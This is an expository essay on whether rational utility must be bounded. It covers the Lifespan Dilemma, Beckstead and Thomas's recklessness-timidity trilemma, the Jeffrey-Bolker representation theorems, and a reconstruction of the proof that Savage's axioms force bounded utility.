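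The customer in the story begins with an 80 percent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and a 20 percent chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, a salesman offers to replace her lifespan of L years with one of 10^L years, but the exchange multiplies her chance of survival by 99.9999 percent, lowering it to 79.99992 percent. He then repeats the exchange many times for free. After about 2.3 billion exchanges, her chance of survival is 1 in 10^1000. If she does survive, the number of years she will live is a tower of about 2.3 billion tens, each the exponent of the one below it. The salesman then offers to return her original gamble for another penny, which would leave her where she started but two cents poorer.

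Yudkowsky rules out some ordinary reasons for refusing. The customer will never run out of memory or other resources, and he thinks she will never run out of new things to enjoy. Nor does she have a reason to refuse just because her utility rises more and more slowly with lifespan. Even if her utility is the base-10 logarithm of the number of years, the first exchange raises it from ten billion to 10^(10^10).

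A customer whose utility rises even more slowly could eventually refuse these offers. Suppose her utility is the number of tens in the tower. She starts with three tens, and each exchange adds one more. After about a million exchanges, another ten is no longer worth a one-in-a-million reduction in her chance of survival. But the salesman can also make offers that grow faster, such as replacing a tower of ten tens with a tower whose height is the number that the first tower represents. If her utility is unbounded, she will always be tempted by some finite lifespan, however slowly her utility rises.

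Yudkowsky admits that the dilemma confuses him and that anyone who wants to avoid the end of the path must refuse a particular step. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a short encyclopedia entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, concludes that refusing seems to require either a bounded utility function or a rule other than maximizing expected utility.

### Aumann's objection to unbounded utility

The economist Robert Aumann had already used the same consequence against unbounded utility in a 1977 comment on the St. Petersburg paradox. As Lehmann summarizes the argument in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, if utilities were unbounded, then for any probability above zero there would be a prize so good that an agent would trade a long and happy life for a gamble with that probability of winning the prize and death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable and concluded that utilities should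 be bounded.

This gamble has only two possible outcomes, whereas Menger's argument for bounded utility needs a game with infinitely many. Someone who thinks nobody could offer such a game can dismiss Menger's argument but must still answer Aumann's. In *Lotteries and Menus*, Shapley (1976) likewise argued that the question of unbounded utility is independent of the St. Petersburg paradox. According to Shapley, the logical difficulty can arise without a lottery, when an agent chooses from a menu of ranked outcomes.

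Aumann also allowed prizes that money can't buy. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he suggests that a prize might be an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain, that leads to sensations the winner has never had before. So an agent could not show that her utility was bounded merely by pointing out that there is a limited amount to buy.

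Lehmann finds Aumann's argument convincing against unbounded utility but not against infinite utility. If a long and happy life has infinite utility, and nothing is better, then no one would risk it for any prize. Lehmann gives the example of a patient who will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will either kill her immediately or give her a long and happy life. Lehmann would not call her irrational if she chose the operation however small its chance of success, although she would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But this doesn't help an agent who always wants more years, because if nothing is better than a long and happy life, then a longer happy life isn't better either.

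Aumann rejects the long shot because it seems unreasonable in itself, while people who accept the risk premise do so because each small risk seems reasonable. An agent who obeys the axioms cannot accept both judgments, since 1,000 small risks add up to a long shot.

### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that giving up expected utility is not enough to escape the argument. In their example, you are on your deathbed when God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

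| Exchanges made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each ticket seems better than the one before, yet the last seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

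- Recklessness: for any payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is so large that this probability of getting it is better than the first payoff for certain.
- Timidity: however small a reduction in probability we consider, there is a case in which no finite increase in the payoff, however large, would make up for a reduction that small.
- Non-transitivity: there are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

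The proof starts with a guaranteed payoff. If a theory is not timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slight reduction in its probability. A finite number of such reductions can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff, so the theory is reckless.

The precise definition of timidity ensures that the reductions don't have to get so small that the probability approaches some threshold without ever falling below it. The definition allows any standard for what counts as a slight reduction, as long as the probabilities that count as close to a given one include all those within some interval around it. Once the probability is near enough to the threshold, one slight reduction brings it to the threshold and another takes it below.

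The proof does not assume that anyone maximizes expected utility. For those who do, preferences are always transitive, so the choice is between the first two features. An agent who maximizes expected utility is reckless about years of life if her utility for them is unbounded above, and timid if it is bounded above. (Theories that ignore very small probabilities avoid recklessness in a different way.)

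Even a reckless agent need not accept all of the devil's offers. If every tenfold increase in lifespan adds the same amount to her utility, she will stop after about 1,000 exchanges, when she still has a 37 percent chance of survival. By then, another tenfold increase would raise her utility by only about 0.1 percent, which is not enough to outweigh the added risk of death. The devil could still persuade her to continue by offering more years, and some finite number would always be enough.

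Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness and timidity both implausible for many kinds of goods. They allow that their argument could support the third option, rejecting transitivity, but they do not pursue it. That option would not help an agent who wants to know whether her utilities are bounded, because no utility function can represent preferences that violate transitivity.

### Where a bounded agent stops

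We can calculate which risks a bounded agent will refuse. With her money held at zero, the agent with the exponential function assigns a utility of u(n) = 1 − exp(−n/50) to n years of life and 0 to immediate death. If she is sure of n years, she will accept a risk r of immediate death for a lifespan of N years when (1 − r) · u(N) > u(n). Since u(N) is always below 1, she refuses every extension when 1 − r ≤ u(n), or equivalently when r ≥ exp(−n/50).

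| Lifespan she is sure of | Extra years that outweigh a 1% risk of death | Risk that no extension can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.9 | 36.8% |
| 100 years | 3.3 | 13.5% |
| 150 years | 10.7 | 5.0% |
| 200 years | 39 | 1.8% |
| 225 years | 115 | 1.1% |
| 230 years | 263 | 1.005% |
| 231 years | no number is enough | 0.985% |

From 50 · ln 100 years, or about 230, she refuses a 1 percent risk even for a billion years. Her tolerance keeps falling as her life gets longer. At 691 years she refuses a one-in-a-million risk, however long the extension, and at 1,000 years she refuses a risk of about two in a billion. The agent with v(n) = n/(n + 1) refuses a 1 percent risk sooner, from 99 years, but her tolerance then falls more slowly. At 1,000 years she would still accept a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

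The agent with the exponential function would accept three of the devil's exchanges and keep the ticket for 1,000 years at a probability of 0.997. A life ten times longer would add almost nothing to her utility, too little to make up for even a 0.1 percent reduction in her chance of survival.

### Whether the refusal is irrational

Her refusal does not violate any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and neither does the reckless agent's decision to give up a certain life for a 1 in 23,000 chance of a longer one. An argument that either agent is irrational must therefore rest on something other than these axioms.

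One could appeal to the individual offers, since it seems unreasonable to turn down a billion years of happy life because of a 1 percent risk of death when the alternative is to live for 231 years. But part of the problem is that the 50 in her utility function makes later years lose their importance quickly. If we replace it with a billion, she will accept a 1 percent risk for some long enough extension unless she is already sure of at least 4.6 billion years. She would then accept ten of the devil's offers and stop with a 99 percent chance of living for ten billion years. It hardly seems cowardly to stop there, with the same ticket that *Expected Value Fanaticism* mentions as one the person on the deathbed could have kept.

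Beckstead and Thomas have another argument that is harder to answer in this way. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this no lower than a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose the mechanism is redesigned to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1 percent failure rate, and that it still saves 999 if it fails. This seems much better. A further redesign with the same failure rate saves 100,000 lives if it works and 998 if it fails, which seems better again. After 1,000 redesigns, there is a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and otherwise nobody is saved. If each redesign was an improvement, this must be better than the original 10 percent chance of saving 1,000, contrary to the timid theory.

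The same series is a problem for the agent with the exponential utility function. Suppose she is certain to live 231 years. She would exchange this for a 99 percent chance of 2,310 years and a 1 percent chance of 230. But she would refuse a second change that raises the 2,310 years to 23,100 and lowers the 230 years to 229. She would turn down a 99 percent chance of another 20,790 years to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing one year.

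This oddity remains if we replace 50 with a billion. She would then refuse a 99 percent chance of living 462 billion years instead of 46.2 billion if it came with a 1 percent chance of losing one year out of 4.6 billion. An agent whose utility approached its bound more slowly could accept more of the changes. But if she always refuses to exchange a certain lifespan for a 99 percent chance of a longer one, she must refuse some change that raises the longer lifespan tenfold and takes only a year off the shorter one.

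Her defenders can explain this refusal in two ways. The first is that very late years add almost nothing to the value of her life. Since she always prefers a longer life, she cannot think that late years are worthless, but she can think that they matter less and less. In that case her refusal is not especially cautious, because she sees almost no difference in value between 2,310 years and 23,100. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a classic statement of the view that extra years have limited value. Beckstead and Thomas are skeptical of it, and they find a bound even less plausible for other goods, such as saving lives.

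The second explanation is that each year is as valuable to her as the last, but she is averse to risk. Expected utility theory allows for this if her utility rises more slowly than the value of her life and approaches a bound even though that value has none. Her refusal would then be ordinary caution. Beckstead and Thomas reply that only extreme risk aversion produces a bound. Many risk-averse agents have unbounded utility, including anyone whose utility follows Bernoulli's logarithm at large values. Arrow and Savage saw no meaning in cardinal utility apart from gambles. On their view, the two explanations would describe the same agent.

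Both sides also rely on intuitions about numbers that nobody can picture. In the working-paper version of their article, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) allow that this might explain away some of our resistance to recklessness. We cannot grasp how good the enormous payoffs are, and in any realistic case we would suspect that the devil was lying or that we were hallucinating. If so, a long shot might be reasonable when the probabilities and payoffs really are as described. But it is just as hard to picture what an agent gives up when she refuses to extend a life of 46 billion years, so our sense that she is making a mistake deserves no more trust.

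One reader of *The Lifespan Dilemma* recommended picking an arbitrary step and refusing it. On this view, the feelings that make each offer attractive never came from a consistent theory and need not form one. A bounded utility function at least makes the stopping point less arbitrary, because the agent's comparisons of shorter lives and smaller risks determine it. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, everyone who obeys the axioms would have to exchange 80 certain years for a 1 in 23,000 chance of some longer life.

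## What Jeffrey's theory lets us read off preferences

The argument from small risks takes the agent's probabilities as given. We assume she believes the treatment has a 1 percent chance of killing her, and infer her utilities from there. If we know only her preferences, we have to infer her probabilities and utilities together. More than one combination may fit those preferences, and her utility may be bounded in one and unbounded in another.

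The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a decision theory in which this can happen and set it out in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for it and proved its main theorems.

### Preferences between propositions

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "I will live to 90" and "I will live to 90 and inherit a million dollars". She prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. Jeffrey calls the utility of a proposition its desirability.

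A proposition can usually come true in better and worse ways, and its desirability is an average over them. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [prob(A) · des(A) + prob(B) · des(B)] / [prob(A) + prob(B)].

For example, suppose she thinks that if she reaches 90, she is three times as likely to be healthy as ill. If reaching 90 has a desirability of 10 in good health and 2 in bad health, then reaching 90 has a desirability of (3 · 10 + 1 · 2)/4 = 8.

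The probabilities in this formula are the agent's own. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory instead lets us attach any probability to any outcome, so she may have to imagine gambles that nobody could arrange. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives the example of making tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. A coin toss that gives her a hundred years of life is no more realistic. In Jeffrey's theory she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, and Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

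Critics object that the theory can lead to bad decisions, because an act's value in it depends on how welcome the news of the act would be, even when the act is only a sign of good results and does not cause them. Broome replies that this is a problem for a theory of decision but not for a theory of valuation. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, likewise gives up Jeffrey's theory as an account of choice but keeps it as an account of rational desire. Since boundedness concerns how much an agent values things, we can set the objection aside.

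### Bolker's axioms

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, states a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. It relies on five assumptions:

- Atomless algebra: the propositions form a complete Boolean algebra, which means that it contains the negation of every proposition in it and the disjunction of any collection of them, even an infinite one. It is also atomless, meaning that every proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones. The agent ranks all of them except the contradiction.
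- Ordering: her ranking is complete and transitive.
- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, then "A or B" is exactly as good as either.
- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, and she is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then she is also indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with A and B.
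- Continuity: suppose a sequence of ever broader (or ever narrower) propositions converges on A, and A ranks strictly between B and C. Then from some point on, the propositions in the sequence also rank between B and C.

Because the algebra has no atoms, no proposition describes a final outcome. Leonard Savage's theory requires final outcomes, and he gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example. Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp and then drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are.

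Averaging resembles the independence axiom but is much weaker, because it covers only mixtures in which each proposition keeps the probability the agent gives it. Impartiality provides a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. If A and B are equally good and C is better, then "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C" only if A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition we use. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that this explanation presupposes the averaging formula, which the axioms are supposed to justify, but adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same weakness.

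According to Bolker's existence theorem, any agent who satisfies all five assumptions has a probability function, prob, and a second function, value, that also adds up over incompatible propositions, so that value(A or B) = value(A) + value(B). She prefers A to B exactly when value(A)/prob(A) is greater than value(B)/prob(B). The quotient value(A)/prob(A) is the desirability of A, and Jeffrey's averaging formula follows from it. In a later paper, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains that averaging and continuity alone would admit rankings too general for decision theory. Impartiality narrows them to those that come from a probability and a desirability.

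### How much freedom remains

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave only the zero point and unit of utility open. Bolker's uniqueness theorem leaves more. A second pair of functions, des′ and prob′, represents the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

des′ = (a · des + b) / (c · des + d)

prob′ = prob · (c · des + d),

and three conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0.
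- c · des(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "I will live to 90 or I won't".
- c · des(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A that the agent ranks.

The first condition makes des′ rise whenever des does, so the ranking stays the same. The second makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the third keeps them all positive. The averaging formula still holds for the new pair because prob′ and prob′ · des′ are both sums of multiples of prob and prob · des, and these two quantities add up over incompatible propositions.

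If c is zero, then d must be 1. The probabilities stay as they were and des′ = a · des + b, so only the zero point and unit of desirability change. If c is not zero, the probabilities change too. The second condition lets us eliminate d, which gives

prob′(A) = prob(A) · (1 + c · [des(A) − des(T)]).

A positive c raises the probability of every proposition better than T and lowers the probability of every proposition worse than T. A negative c does the opposite. A proposition exactly as desirable as T keeps its probability.

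An agent's preferences fix her probabilities completely if her desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. The factor in round brackets must be positive for every proposition. If desirability has no upper bound, a negative c would make the factor negative for some good enough proposition. If it has no lower bound, a positive c would do the same for some bad enough one. So when desirability has neither bound, c must be zero. Her preferences then also fix her desirabilities up to a zero point and unit, so every representation of them is unbounded.

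If an agent's desirabilities are bounded on even one side, her preferences don't fully determine her probabilities or her desirabilities. Hájek notes in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* that infinitely many probability functions then represent her equally well.

### A bounded and an unbounded version of the same preferences

Suppose an agent thinks she has 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two decades left to live. The desirability of having 2^k decades left is 2^k, and its probability is (3/4) · 4^(−k), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probabilities add up to 1. The desirability of T is the expected number of decades, which is

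3/4 + 3/8 + 3/16 + … = 3/2.

Now let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/3 and d = 1/2. All three conditions hold, since ad − bc = 1/2, c · des(T) + d = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and 2^k/3 + 1/2 is always positive. The new desirabilities are 2^k/(2^k/3 + 1/2), which approach 3 but never reach it.

| Decades left | Old desirability | Old probability | New desirability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 1.200 | 0.625 |
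| 2 | 2 | 0.188 | 1.714 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.047 | 2.182 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.012 | 2.526 | 0.037 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.003 | 2.743 | 0.017 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 in 1.4 million | 2.996 | 1 in 4,090 |

In the new representation, long lives are less desirable than before but more probable, and the two changes offset each other exactly. The proposition that she has either one or two decades left has an old desirability of (0.75 · 1 + 0.1875 · 2)/0.9375 = 1.2. The proposition that she has any number of decades left except two has an old desirability of 1.125/0.8125, or about 1.38, so she prefers the second proposition to the first. In the new representation, their desirabilities are 1.33 and 1.44, and she still prefers the second. If we had changed the desirabilities of the individual lifespans but kept the old probabilities, the two propositions would have had desirabilities of 1.30 and 1.28, which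 would reverse her preference.

The rows of the table only illustrate an atomless algebra, because a single lifespan is not a fully specific proposition. Having two decades left, for example, divides into having two decades left with rain tomorrow and having two decades left without rain tomorrow, and each of these divides further. If the agent cares only about how long she lives, every part of a row has the same desirability as the row, and the calculation applies to all propositions built from these parts.

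Other values of c also work. A negative c would give very long lives a negative probability. The worst proposition has a desirability of 1, which is 1/2 less than T's, so its factor is 1 − c/2, and any positive c below 2 is allowed. All of these values make desirability bounded, and only c = 0 leaves it unbounded.

The same thing happens whenever desirability is bounded below but not above, since a small enough positive c always satisfies the conditions. Following Jeffrey, Broome adds that, conversely, if a bounded desirability function never reaches its upper bound, some choice of coefficients turns it into one that is unbounded above. Broome takes this to show that unbounded utility need not mean that anything is extremely desirable.

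### Years, money and the worst that can happen

The two agents from the beginning, with u(n) = n and v(n) = n/(n + 1), are related in this way. If we start with an agent whose utility is u, multiply her probability for each way of living n years by n + 1, and rescale the results to add up to 1, we get the probabilities of an agent with utility v who ranks every proposition as she does.

This seems to conflict with their choices between ten years for certain and a coin toss for 100 years or 1 year, where the agent with u took the toss and the agent with v took the ten years. But in that case both agents thought the coin was fair. In Jeffrey's theory, the toss is the proposition "heads and 100 years, or tails and 1 year". If the agent with u thinks the two halves are equally probable, her counterpart with v must think the odds are 101 to 2 in favor of heads. The toss is then worth 101/103,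 or about 0.98, to the counterpart, and ten years are worth only 0.91, so she takes the toss as well.

The risk premise has the same problem. Suppose the agent with u thinks a treatment has a 1 percent chance of killing her immediately and will otherwise let her live for 100 years. Her counterpart with v accepts it whenever she does, but puts the risk of death at 1 in 10,000. If the treatment offers 1,000 years instead, her counterpart puts the risk at about 1 in 99,000. So in the bounded representation the risk shrinks as the offered life gets longer. The premise requires a fixed risk, and we cannot tell from her preferences alone whether she would accept one at every step.

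The argument from trading years against money also depends on her probabilities. Suppose her utility is x = n/50 + m/1,000,000, where n is years and m is dollars. This utility is additive, so she is indifferent between the both-or-neither toss and the one-or-the-other toss if she considers both fair. But the same preferences can also be represented by the utility x/(x + 1), which is bounded and not additive. With the lifespans of 50 and 100 years used earlier, both tosses are then worth 2/3 to her, because in this representation she thinks heads is twice as likely as tails in the both-or-neither toss. Her indifference is therefore evidence of additive utility only if we know that she considers both tosses fair.

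Even the agent with the exponential utility function, our example of bounded utility, has a counterpart with the unbounded utility function exp(n/50 + m/1,000,000). The counterpart thinks long and rich lives are correspondingly less probable than the original agent does.

These transformations work because there is a limit to how bad the agent's situation can get. If she thinks that nothing is worse than dying now with no money, that outcome is the limit. If she also always wants more, no proposition is best for her, so in Jeffrey's theory her preferences have both bounded and unbounded representations and do not by themselves commit her to either.

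It would be different if things could also get worse without limit. She might owe ever larger debts, with each further million as bad as the last, or live longer and longer in agony. If her desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, no change of probabilities can make them bounded. The same is true of an agent whose utility is the logarithm of her lifespan, because her utility falls without limit as her lifespan approaches zero. So whether a person's preferences commit her to unbounded utility for good things can depend on her preferences about bad ones.

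Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explains what unbounded preferences are like. Such preferences cannot have a best or worst proposition, but some bounded preferences also lack both. Jeffrey gives a necessary and sufficient condition for unboundedness, but Broome finds it hard to grasp intuitively.

### Adding comparative beliefs

One response is that we should not look only at preferences. Joyce assumes that an agent also has a confidence ranking, which compares how likely she thinks propositions are. She can be more confident of rain than of snow even if none of her preferences reveal it.

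Joyce combines Bolker's axioms with axioms for the confidence ranking that go back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and must place a tautology above a contradiction. If Z is incompatible with X and with Y, the agent must be at least as confident in X as in Y exactly when she is at least as confident in "X or Z" as in "Y or Z". The mathematician C. Villegas proved that exactly one probability function fits the ranking if we add a continuity axiom and assume there are no atoms. Joyce also requires the agent's beliefs and preferences to cohere. If every probability function that fits her preferences makes X more probable than Y, she must be more confident in X than in Y.

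We can tell the two representations in the table apart with a single comparison. Suppose the agent will toss a coin that she considers fair, and she doesn't care how it lands. We ask whether she is more confident that she has one decade left and the coin will land heads, or that she has more than one decade left. The first is more likely under the old probabilities (0.375 to 0.25), but the second is more likely under the new ones (0.375 to 0.3125).

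To settle the matter completely, we need only her exact probability for one proposition that is better or worse than T, because each value of c gives that proposition a different probability. If her probability of having exactly one decade left is 0.75, c is zero and her desirabilities are unbounded. If it is lower, even 0.74, they are bounded.

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a 1999 book chapter, Joyce extends this approach to beliefs and preferences under a supposition. The resulting probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero point and unit.

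Some theorists want to derive all of an agent's beliefs from her preferences. Joyce thinks that this gets the relation between belief and desire wrong. If beliefs did derive from preferences, a person with bounded preferences could not compare the probabilities of some very good and very bad propositions, though she could if she felt more strongly about them. Joyce's counterexample is a Buddhist who has extinguished all her desires. She has no preferences from which we could infer her beliefs, but she can still think that some events are unlikely.

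Joyce also argues that rival theories get unique probabilities only by assuming that the agent has preferences about very strange prospects. The economist Peter Fishburn's theory, for example, requires an act so good in a disaster, and so bad otherwise, that the agent would rather perform it if an asteroid were about to destroy all life than if a thousand years of peace lay ahead. Joyce doubts that any such act exists.

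Joyce adds the beliefs to make the probabilities unique, not to allow unbounded utility. Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons never to have unbounded preferences, and mentions the St. Petersburg paradox as one. But the added beliefs do not rule out such preferences. They only ensure that there is a definite answer to whether a particular agent's utility is bounded.

### Adding preferences between conditionals

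Richard Bradley relies only on preferences, but uses more of them than Jeffrey does. The dissertation *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats the lack of unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory as an instance of the familiar problem that more than one combination of beliefs and desires can explain a person's behavior. Bradley solves this by letting the person also rank conditionals, such as "if the coin lands heads, I will live for 100 years".

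Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives a version in which the desirability of a pair of conditionals is

des(if F then G, and if not F then H) = prob(F) · des(F and G) + prob(not F) · des(not F and H).

This resembles Jeffrey's formula for a disjunction, but the weights are different. To evaluate "heads and 100 years, or tails and 1 year", the agent has to consider how likely she is to get heads with 100 years and tails with 1 year, whereas for "if heads, 100 years, and if tails, 1 year" she needs only the probabilities of heads and tails. We can check whether she considers the coin fair by swapping the two prizes. If she is indifferent to the swap, and does not care about the coin itself, she considers heads and tails equally probable. We can then tell the agents with u and v apart, because the one with u prefers the pair of conditionals to ten years and the one with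 v prefers the ten years.

Bradley proves that an agent whose preferences between conditionals satisfy the axioms has a unique probability function and a desirability function that is unique up to the choice of scale. Her preferences would then determine whether her utility is bounded.

But one of Bradley's axioms already settles whether desirabilities are bounded. It requires that for any two prospects there is a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs, measured from T as zero. It also requires that for every prospect there is another whose desirability is the negative of the first's. If living to 100 has a desirability of 1, there must be prospects with desirabilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a negative counterpart for each. Every agent who satisfies the axiom and is not indifferent to everything therefore has unbounded desirabilities in both directions.

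Bradley presents the axiom as a technical assumption, so this is not an argument that rational agents must be like that. Bradley says that one could restrict the axiom to prospects within certain bounds, though the mathematics would be more complicated. Bradley also assumes that further details can always make a better prospect exactly as good or bad as a worse one, and admits that this is a strong condition. It resembles the assumption about the asteroid that Joyce objects to. So both ways of making the probabilities unique have a drawback. Joyce's requires facts about belief that preferences do not reveal, and Bradley's requires preferences about many conditionals that a person may never have considered.

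### Why every desirability is finite

Although desirability can be unbounded in Jeffrey's theory, no single proposition can have infinite desirability. Suppose A had infinite desirability, and B was incompatible with A and had finite desirability. If A has positive probability, the average of the two is infinite, so "A or B" would be as good as A. But the agent prefers A to B, so by the averaging axiom "A or B" must be worse than A. For a similar reason, no proposition that she ranks can have zero probability. If B had zero probability, it would not affect the average, and "A or B" would again be as good as A.

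This limits the probabilities that an agent with unbounded desirabilities can have. In the table of decades, each time the desirability doubles, the probability falls to a quarter of what it was, which keeps the expected number of decades at 3/2. If the probability had only halved each time, as in the St. Petersburg game, T would have been infinitely desirable. So an agent with the same desirabilities cannot think she has even a small chance of playing that game for decades of life, at least if she trusts the coin and the offer.

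Some theories, such as Savage's, let us attach any prize to any event, so we could construct the game for her whatever she believed. Jeffrey's theory does not allow this, because it contains only the propositions she actually ranks, with the probabilities she actually gives them.

### Jeffrey's reply to the St. Petersburg game

Jeffrey devotes a section of *The Logic of Decision* to the game. According to the passages that Hájek quotes, Jeffrey says that anyone who offers it "is a liar", because nobody has an unlimited bank. He adds that if the Treasury printed enough money to cover any prize, inflation would make each further dollar worth less, and the expected desirability of the game would presumably be finite. He says that similar remarks apply to prizes that money cannot buy, and considers a version that pays 2^n years of life in good health. He concludes that in every case the prospect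 of playing is either illusory or finitely desirable.

The answer about money is more convincing than the one about life. Inflation explains why a trillion printed dollars would buy little, but it doesn't reduce the value of a trillion healthy years. If an agent values each year as much as the last, the only reply left is that the offer is illusory.

Hájek doubts that this is enough. An agent might wrongly believe that the offer is genuine. Even if she gives that a probability of only one in a trillion, the problem remains, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. To avoid it, she would have to give the offer's being genuine a probability of zero. This would be awkward for Jeffrey, who held that we need not be certain of anything outside logic and mathematics.

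One could instead require every agent's desirabilities to be bounded. But in Jeffrey's theory every agent's preferences would then leave her probabilities indeterminate, and Hájek finds it implausible that rationality should demand this. (If we add Joyce's confidence rankings, bounded agents can have definite probabilities too, so the objection loses much of its force.)

Hájek thinks that the best reading of Jeffrey's reply puts a joint constraint on probabilities and desirabilities. The faster the prizes grow, the faster their probabilities must shrink. The agent can comply by becoming more doubtful that the bank will pay as the prizes get larger. She might give probability 1/2^100 to the coin first landing heads on toss 100, but a much smaller probability to this happening and the bank then paying. But the laws of probability allow her to be certain that the bank will pay. If she is, her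 opinions about the coin have to depend on the prizes, which seems odd and may conflict with the principle that her degrees of belief should match the chances.

The agent with v(n) = n/(n + 1) shows what such opinions would look like. If she thinks she is playing the game for 2^k years with a fair coin, it is worth about three and a quarter years to her. Her preferences also fit an agent with u(n) = n who values the game at the same three and a quarter years. But this agent thinks the coin has a 71 percent chance of landing heads on the first toss, and only about a 1 in 247,000 chance of first landing heads on the tenth, where a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance. From preferences between propositions alone, we could not tell whether an agent has bounded utility, or unbounded utility and peculiar views about coins.

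Hájek also asks whether the axioms behind the constraint are requirements of rationality. Transitivity plausibly is, but completeness, continuity and the absence of atoms look more like assumptions that make the mathematics work. In defense of these assumptions, Hájek observes that someone who valued a prize as highly as the St. Petersburg game would be indifferent between getting it for certain and having a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, which seems irrational. But this counts only against infinite desirabilities, because an agent whose desirabilities are unbounded but all finite would always prefer the certain prize.

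## Axioms for infinite gambles that rule unbounded utility out

Jeffrey's agent ranks only the prospects she thinks might come about, so she may never have to evaluate a St. Petersburg game. The agent in Savage's 1954 theory has to evaluate it because she ranks all acts, and an act is any function from states of the world to outcomes, whether or not anyone could perform it.

Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded, although he did not intend them to limit how good an outcome can be. Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this consequence, according to Wakker (1993), *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. The result appears in Fishburn (1970), *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, and Savage acknowledged it in a footnote to the 1972 second edition of his book. Arrow found that a similar set of axioms had the same consequence.

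### Savage's seven axioms

Savage's axioms use the idea of a preference given an event. An agent prefers act f to act g given an event if she prefers f to g once we change both acts to have the same outcomes whenever the event does not happen. In words, the axioms are:

- P1: her ranking of all acts is complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
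- P3: if she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event that she does not treat as impossible.
- P4: which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: she is not indifferent between all acts.
- P6: if she prefers f to g, then for any outcome we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing f or g to give that outcome on one of them would not alter her preference.
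- P7: if she prefers f to every outcome that g could give her, then f is at least as good as g. If she prefers every outcome that g could give her to f, then g is at least as good as f. Both rules also hold given any event.

This is Fishburn's version of P7. Savage's is slightly stronger, because it also applies when some outcomes of g are just as good as f, rather than worse.

The first six axioms give the agent a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to its zero point and unit. They also ensure that she ranks acts with finitely many possible outcomes by expected utility. P7 extends this to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. It looks harmless. For example, if she would rather have ten certain years of life than anything a gamble could give her, P7 stops her from preferring the gamble.

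### The proof that utility is bounded

An agent who satisfies all seven axioms cannot have utility u(n) = n for n years of life. We can reconstruct a proof using a game that gives her 2^k years if a fair coin first lands heads on toss k.

The first step is to show that she prefers the game to any guaranteed lifespan. Consider a shortened game with the same prizes for the first n tosses, which gives her two years if they all land tails. It has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility slightly above n, so she prefers it to n guaranteed years. The full game differs from it only when the first n tosses all land tails, and then every prize in the full game is longer than two years. By P7, the full game is at least as good as two years given that event. By P2, it is then at least as good as the shortened game overall, so she also prefers it to n guaranteed years. This holds for every n, so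 she prefers the full game to any guaranteed lifespan.

We now raise the prize for heads on the first toss from two years to four. The new game differs from the original only when the first toss lands heads, and she prefers four years to two, so P2 and P3 imply that she prefers the new game.

But every prize in the improved game is still a finite lifespan, and she prefers the original game to every finite lifespan. P7 therefore implies that the original game is at least as good as the improved one, which contradicts the previous step.

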